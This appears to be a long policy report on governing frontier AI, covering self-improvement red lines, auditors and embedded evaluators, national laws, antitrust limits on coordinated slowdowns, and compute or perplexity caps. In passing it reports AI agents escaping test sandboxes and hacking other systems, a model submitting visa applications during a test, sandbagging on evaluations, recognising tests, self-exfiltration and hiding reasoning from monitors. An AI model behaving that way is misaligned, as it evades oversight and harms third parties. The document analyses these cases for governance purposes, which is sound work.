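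The campaign does not endorse particular red lines and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, possibly with help from the UN's new scientific panel. Six subjects came up repeatedly at its workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Agreeing on measurable, enforceable thresholds is harder than agreeing on subjects. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes closed-door talks, held after the campaign's launch, on how diplomats could arrive at such thresholds.

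### What counts as autonomous self-improvement?

The Beijing red line on self-improvement depends on human approval, but Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that nobody has settled what meaningful approval is. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code while people choose which problems to work on. If a manager's signature on a year-long research programme counts as approval, the red line forbids almost nothing, but if a person has to approve every code change, developers may have crossed it already. A workable rule might require someone who understands how the company trains and tests the model to approve each large training run.

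Negotiators would also have to decide whether to ban unapproved self-improvement or the ability to do it. IDAIS wrote that no system should be "able to" improve itself without approval, so a model could cross the line even if it never used that ability. The statement also covers creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so a model that trained a better successor would cross the line even if it left itself unchanged.

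Clymer and colleagues developed their proposals at a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They define a point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering", even if people still contribute. A company reaches it when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than losing half of its software engineers and researchers. Suppose a company completes 100 projects a year, but would complete only 60 without its agents, or 70 with the agents and half of those staff. It has reached this point because losing the agents would reduce its output by 40 projects, compared with 30 for losing half the staff.

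Testers would have to estimate these figures, because no company will dismiss half its staff to measure them directly. Such estimates would be easy to dispute. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, vary widely.

Clymer and colleagues' other threshold concerns how quickly AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Agents cross it if they could do this within about a year, with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. The only direct test would be to let the agents try, which the threshold should prevent. Testers would have to give them smaller tasks and extrapolate, and an agent that performed badly on purpose would look safer than it was.

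Clymer and colleagues offer both thresholds as aids to discussion, not as triggers for action. They also recommend four precautions that developers can start on before anyone settles the definitions:

- Understand how the company trains and tests its models, even when AI does most of the work.
- Detect AI agents that use large amounts of compute without permission.
- Tell the home government quickly about any new catastrophic risk.
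- Secure the software against theft, including by the AI itself.

In 2025 they estimated that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a roadmap that postponed these measures until the wording was final could start them too late.

The later *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* opposes fully automated self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". A conference of Nobel laureates and other experts issued it on 16 July 2026, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The Beijing wording requires people to approve the work and take part in it, while the Rome wording would let them leave it to the AI as long as they can monitor and stop it.

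The Rome rule is easier to test in one respect, because inspectors could order a halt and time how long it takes. The monitoring is harder to judge, because if AI systems do it, someone has to show that those systems are trustworthy. A halt also achieves little if the AI has already copied itself to computers the company does not control.

### What rivals can share

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite this example and ask which AI safety research would carry similarly little risk.

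They consider the danger that joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or let a rival plant a hidden flaw. Safety and capability are often hard to separate. For example, training models on human ratings made them safer but also more useful.

| Joint work | Main danger | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | A rival learns about chips or data-centre security, or plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in the open and pay people to find flaws |
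| Shared protocols, such as rules for reporting accidents | A state shapes the standards to suit its own companies | Write down what all sides already know and avoid military subjects |
| Shared infrastructure, such as software and computers for research | A partner uses it to build more capable or harmful AI | Share general testing software and put safeguards on shared computers |
| Tests of what models can do | Methods that draw out a model's full ability also help to improve it | Share tests on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

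Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier subjects for cooperation than infrastructure and tests. Casper and Mindermann are more optimistic about tests, and cite Bucknall and colleagues when they list some risk evaluations as an area of mutual interest. These views are compatible if rivals share some tests and withhold others. A test for false statements reveals little sensitive information, but a realistic test of cyberattacks may require details of a country's own defences. Sharing even a simple testing technique can help rivals improve their products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers see its full ability, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

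Casper and Mindermann identify some material that developers could share with almost no downside. One example is filters that remove child abuse images and weapons instructions from training data, since no developer benefits from having that content. Another is accident reports. Competing aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus already share safety information. Sharing research on how models recognize tests is riskier, because a list of the cues that reveal a test would help honest testers but also a developer that wanted its model to spot those cues.

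### Safety as a global public good

Everyone can benefit from a public good, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Published safety knowledge has the same qualities, which helps explain why companies produce too little of it. Suppose a new safety method would cost $10 million to develop and save each of five developers $3 million in expected losses. The method is worth developing because it would save $15 million in total, but no developer will pay $10 million to save $3 million, and each would rather wait for another to pay.

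If the method would save a single developer or state $12 million, that party would pay for it whatever the others did, and the problem would disappear. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may sometimes be in this position, but they warn that a power acting alone could also intensify the race.

The label "public good" fits published safety knowledge better than it fits safe behaviour. Anyone can use a published test, but only the developer can decide to run it on a new model and delay the launch if the result is bad. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety as a shared task could make the few companies and states that build frontier models less accountable. They add that sharing safety methods can spread capabilities with military uses, and that badly designed safety requirements could keep poorer countries from using AI to reduce poverty. Safety research also differs from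 a public good like clean air, which doesn't tempt anyone to pollute more. In some of the race models, better safety research leads rivals to speed up.

### Agreements without obligations

None of these statements is binding. In 2024, IDAIS called on developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Two years later, Casper and Mindermann report that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and that some companies revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier risk thresholds. A sceptic could add that a company can send a researcher to Singapore to appear responsible without changing its practices.

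Casper and Mindermann largely accept the objection. They present the document as a scientific consensus, not policy, and they doubt that a lack of science is the main obstacle to managing the risks. They argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but market incentives were too weak to make companies use them. Better methods therefore need to come with stronger incentives and ways to hold developers accountable.

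This reply is convincing where a remedy already exists. For example, researchers know a lot about keeping abuse images out of training data, and the main task is to get every developer to do it. The reply is less convincing for test awareness and worst-case risks, because nobody has yet invented reliable tests that a law could require. Governments can still help by requiring developers to publish more evidence, as Casper and Mindermann urge. If companies had to report every case in which a model recognised a test, researchers would have a better chance of designing tests that it could not recognise.

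## What must companies and national governments put in place?

Suppose the United States promised China that no American company would release a model that failed an agreed safety test. Without the governance foundations to hold its companies to this, the US government could make the promise intending to keep it and still fail to do so. These foundations include legal powers, auditors, reporting channels and liability (the duty to pay for harm).

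At the end of 2026, the three largest jurisdictions have different parts in place:

| Foundation | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to test | The European Commission can demand access and run tests | Companies may offer access before release | Public services need a security assessment before launch |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No dedicated federal law, but the government has used export controls | Regulators can block or suspend a public service |
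| Outside auditors | A code of practice calls for them, with exceptions | Six companies have promised to hire them | Companies may assess themselves |
| Incident reports | Mandatory | Mandatory in California; a federal system is planned | Mandatory for serious cybersecurity incidents |
| Protection for staff | The EU's whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act | California protects some reports | General protection for people who report cybersecurity offences |
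| Liability | New product rules cover software from 9 December 2026 | Mostly state law | General civil law |

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

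A voluntary code of practice adds detail. For example, a company that signs it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own parameters to outside computers.

The first test of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI because their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can act against a model once it is on sale, but not during the tests in which these accidents happened.

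China also focuses on what reaches the public. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Technical requirements from 2024 call for assessors to ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks on the accompanying list concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

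The Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore use a dangerous model to build its successor without going through this assessment. The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control, but only as guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for closer monitoring of AI risks but sets no capability thresholds. China already has a system for checking models before launch. To keep a promise about dangerous capabilities, it would also have to test for those capabilities and inspect models inside the laboratories that develop them.

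### Licensing by letter in the United States

American officials test frontier models by agreement with the companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it sets no threshold for biological weapons or loss of control.

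Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it can't reliably sort its users by nationality. The department did not publish its legal basis for the order. It most likely used export control rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, at once and without public consultation. It had sent such letters to block chip sales to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

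Existing law may not allow this. Export controls apply most clearly to a model's parameters, but customers never receive these because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. The government would have to argue that the model's answers, or access to it, count as exports. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the rules probably don't fit. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

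The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The two sides had no agreed test or neutral assessor to settle the matter.

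The government restored access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. It received permission for a general release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only.

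The Center often criticizes President Trump, but it does not object to the power itself. It wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Without such limits, it warns, a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. Any licensing law would also have to address free speech. It is unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends including speech protections either way.

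The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but has not published it. In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for its release so that Congress can use it in writing a law. One open question raised in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company might not be able to let another country's AI safety institute test its model under a shared roadmap.

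An international promise must be based on a rule whose application other governments can predict. The US government has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market within a day, but foreign governments can't know which test result would make it do so again, or whether it would act on the same result if the company were one the president favors.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers how companies supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board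 committee receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on several (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet.

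Listed companies already control their accounts in a similar way, with internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee. But the law requires those audits, and accountants follow common standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump calls it "morally binding", and a company could meet the January deadline with standards it wrote itself. The accord also sets no date for the auditors to finish, so by February a foreign government might know that each of the six companies has an auditor but not what the auditors have found. Microsoft also develops frontier models but is not one of the six.

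Accident reporting is at a similar stage. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the State Department said in October that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The White House task force on AI then warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force is building a system to warn the government early about breaches and hacks, but discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

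California law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day limit is more than twice as long as the six days over which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's bill

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law to fill these gaps. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Such a developer would have to:

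- test its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research;
- publish the results in summary, along with regular reports on the risk from the company's activities as a whole;
- hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the tests and risk reports;
- protect its models and training systems against thieves inside and outside the company.

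The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei compares this to the approval of aircraft in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A government agency could do the testing, or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

The draft bill that Politico published in October was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June proposal, was not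 by itself a ground for blocking a model. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He adds that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Much of the problem is the word "imminent". If an evaluator found that a model could guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus, but that the work would take a year, a company's lawyers could argue that the danger, though serious, isn't imminent. Nobody can recall the model's parameters once they are public.

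Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers that people take a draft bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants, so a weak one lowers the starting point for negotiations.

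A better defence of a narrow power is that officials may abuse a broad one. Anthropic had just lost two models to a letter that cited no published standard. But published tests and a quick appeal to a court would also guard against abuse, without making the government wait until a disaster was close.

The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should do this only with a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite that part after the criticism.

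The same issue divides opinion on other bills. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and create independent verification organisations, but it would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal framework proposed by July but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows the suspension clause.

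### What an outside assessor can see

All these plans depend on outside assessors. A one-off audit begins when a company hands over a finished model, a report or a set of records. The auditor can repeat tests and look for mistakes, but sees only what the company provides and has limited time. METR's investigators, for example, had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

Suppose a developer finds in April that its model deceives testers, and trains the model against that test until it passes. An auditor who arrives in June would find a model that passes. An embedded evaluator would have seen the April result and could ask whether the training removed the deception or taught the model to hide it.

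Amodei wants embedded evaluators for this reason. Under Anthropic's September 2026 commitment, these evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. But they have no legal power over the company.

Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares them, do have such power:

| | One-off auditor | Embedded evaluator | Bank supervisor in the United States |
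|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | A finished model or selected records | Daily work, including training and failed tests | Nearly all of the bank's records |
| Who grants access | The company | The company | The law |
| Who pays | Usually the company | Negotiable | Often the banks, through compulsory fees |
| What they can publish | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the agreement allows | Very little, because findings are confidential |
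| What they can order | Nothing | Nothing | Changes to how the bank operates |

Banking is therefore a good model for access and authority but a poor one for publication. Customers and foreign governments would learn little from AI supervisors who worked under the same secrecy. One solution is to give the full report to a regulator and publish the conclusions, noting where the company removed evidence. METR already tells readers when Anthropic has redacted important evidence, and Anthropic's June proposal would require evaluators to publish their reviews.

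Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator inside an AI company needs a deadline by which the company must respond, and someone to turn to if the company misses it.

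It is harder to settle how evaluators should be paid. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator who criticized a developer might not be hired again the next year. After the Enron scandal, Congress made board committees responsible for hiring a listed company's auditors. It also created a body to inspect the auditors, funded by a levy on companies. AI has no such body yet. California has ordered a register of AI auditors, but IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* puts the deadline at January 2029.

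### The OpenAI dismissals

Even an embedded evaluator relies on employees to explain what the records mean. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

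The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers passed on and what OpenAI had authorised. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an evaluator who leaked model parameters or a security flaw could do great harm. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably share less than they are allowed to. A written rule could let staff answer any safety question from an approved evaluator and make the evaluator responsible for keeping the answers secret.

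The law does little to protect staff who share safety concerns with private evaluators. California protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to authorities such as the state's attorney general, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't extend this protection to reports made to evaluators such as METR. A government that wants to rely on evaluators could protect those reports too.

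### Paying for the damage

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has thought of the danger. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, so people can claim for an injury without proving that the developer was negligent, though they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. In the United States, claims fall mostly under state law, which courts have barely applied to autonomous AI agents.

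Liability works best when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. If a developer worth $300 billion risks causing $3 trillion in damage, it can lose at most a tenth of what its victims would lose, so it has too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would want to inspect the developer before setting a price, but there are also limits to what insurers can pay. For the largest dangers, the power to stop a developer from releasing a system matters more than the right to sue it afterwards.

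### How rivals can share safety findings

Companies can do some of this work together without waiting for a government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one company finds a phrase that gets past its filters on biological weapons, it can warn the others before criminals try the phrase on them.

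In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models and published the results. Each relaxed some external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Anthropic's Claude models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed the Claude models on many alignment tests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

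Rivals have the motive and skill to find each other's faults, so such tests are a useful addition to audits. But both companies chose models that were already released, so the tests could not have delayed a launch, and they revealed nothing about the unreleased systems that now worry researchers most.

Shared data on accidents could be valuable in AI, as it is in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before publishing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. AI companies have less reason to be frank, because an incident report may lead to a lawsuit or help a competitor win customers. A similar system could protect companies that report accidents early and punish those that conceal them.

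### Why agreeing on speed is legally harder

Competition law forbids agreements between rivals that restrict competition. US courts treat agreements to fix prices or cut output as illegal regardless of their benefits, but for most other kinds of cooperation they weigh the benefits against the harm. Sharing a test for deception would usually be allowed, since it improves every company's product and leaves each free to decide what to sell. A 1984 law, later extended, also reduces the legal risk of joint research. Sharing launch dates and training plans is riskier, because rivals who know them can coordinate without a formal agreement.

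Alder may therefore tell Birch that its model deceives testers and explain how it found out. Birch may then decide on its own to delay its release by three months. But if the two companies agree to delay their releases, customers go without two new products for three months because of a deal between competitors, and a court could treat that deal like an agreement to cut output.

Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, an association of American engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, since cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back a technology that protected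 the public, whereas Alder and Birch would be delaying a dangerous one. But the case still shows that companies can break the law by agreeing on how far to develop a product, even if they never discuss its price.

Companies can avoid the problem if a government imposes the delay, because each is then obeying the law instead of a private agreement. They may also lobby together for such a law. Amodei's plan for limits on the pace of development relies on government support for this reason.

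Another possibility is a narrow antitrust exemption modelled on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Federal officials used this procedure in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. An exemption for AI could cover only delays for stated safety reasons, require officials to attend meetings and expire unless the government renewed it. It would protect companies only from American law, so developers who also sell in Europe would need the European Commission to accept the arrangement.

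## How could the pace of development be set jointly?

Even if competition law let developers slow down together, they would still have to agree on what to slow down and how to measure it. The heads of several leading companies endorsed pacing in 2026 before anyone had settled on a measure.

### From a staff statement to a speed limit

*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. A month later, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated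 AI development".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They proposed no limit, trigger or date, and they asked nothing of their own employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

The first of Amodei's two essays followed in September, with a plan in three steps:

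1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can verify any later promise about pace.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Altman replied within hours that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Trent reports that Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, also agreed. Of the three replies, only Altman's contained a promise that outsiders could later check. President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said that pacing would give China an advantage.

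In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the most concrete of the new ideas. Amodei considers it harmless to use AI to filter data and speed up calculations, as developers have done for years, but he thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without human involvement. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would apply only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones. A government agency could lengthen it substantially.

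Anthropic's own 14-day delay is an experiment and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Parekh reports.

### Where OpenAI differs

OpenAI would limit how capable a model becomes early in training rather than how soon the company may use it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text and proposed that developers use this measure to set common limits. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman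 said he hoped the whole field would agree to such limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered two weeks later by publishing Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but argued that this one has serious flaws as a limit. He also describes limits that each company could adopt individually. These carry less antitrust risk than a joint promise but are easier to abandon. Anthropic has also said it has talked with OpenAI about pacing, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 (*Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流*, 2026).

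### Training compute

The number of operations in a training run is the simplest thing to limit. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and training needs chips that inspectors can count. A cap would forbid any run above a certain size, whereas a threshold, like the 10²⁶ operations in Californian and New York law, only triggers duties such as safety reports.

Both become less effective as algorithms improve, because each operation then achieves more. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10,000 chips today.

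| Years from now | What a run of 10²⁶ operations is worth with today's algorithms | Chips needed to match today's run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3,333 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1,111 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 370 |

After three years, a developer that obeys the cap can train a model that would take 27 times the permitted compute today. To keep permitted models no stronger than today's, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. If AI took over more of the research and the yearly gain rose from threefold to sixfold and then twelvefold, the developer could train a model after three years that would take 216 times the permitted compute today, and 46 chips would be enough to match the strongest model the cap allows now.

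Anthropic's disclosures suggest this is already a practical problem. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

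One response is to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic has proposed since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. But if efficiency triples every year, a threshold ten times lower offsets only about two years of progress.

The implications are worse for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that one such plan would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, smaller clusters matter much sooner. A commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have needed more.

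Regulators could instead cap the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments, generating artificial training data and the later stages of training use so much of it. This cap would therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms, unlike a cap on single training runs.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would exempt serving customers and narrowly defined safety and product work, and ignore anything that uses little compute. But a company could evade the cap by relabeling a coding experiment as product development. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave some capability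 research uncounted, and they suggest dropping the safety and product exemptions if these cause too many disputes.

### Measured capability

A limit on capability would not depend on how efficiently a developer uses its chips. OpenAI's proposed measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely continuations.

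Pachocki argues for using the loss because this single number summarises a wide range of abilities and can still measure progress when ordinary tests have become too easy. Developers also know the loss before they begin reinforcement learning, so they could stop before that stage, which may bring its own dangers.

But the measure misses everything a model learns in that later stage. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index.

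| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set in 2023 would have done little to slow the company. A limit would do more now, because loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3.

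Developers could also deliberately make their loss look worse. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a small change to the data or to the last part of training. Such a change would cost the developer little because customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan argues that a low score on a general capability index is harder to fake because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

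His last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can make models less safe. If one of thousands of training tasks rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training amplifies the mistake. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest pretraining to 2.67 for the one with the strongest. This evidence is thin, as Kaplan concedes, because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to realise it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

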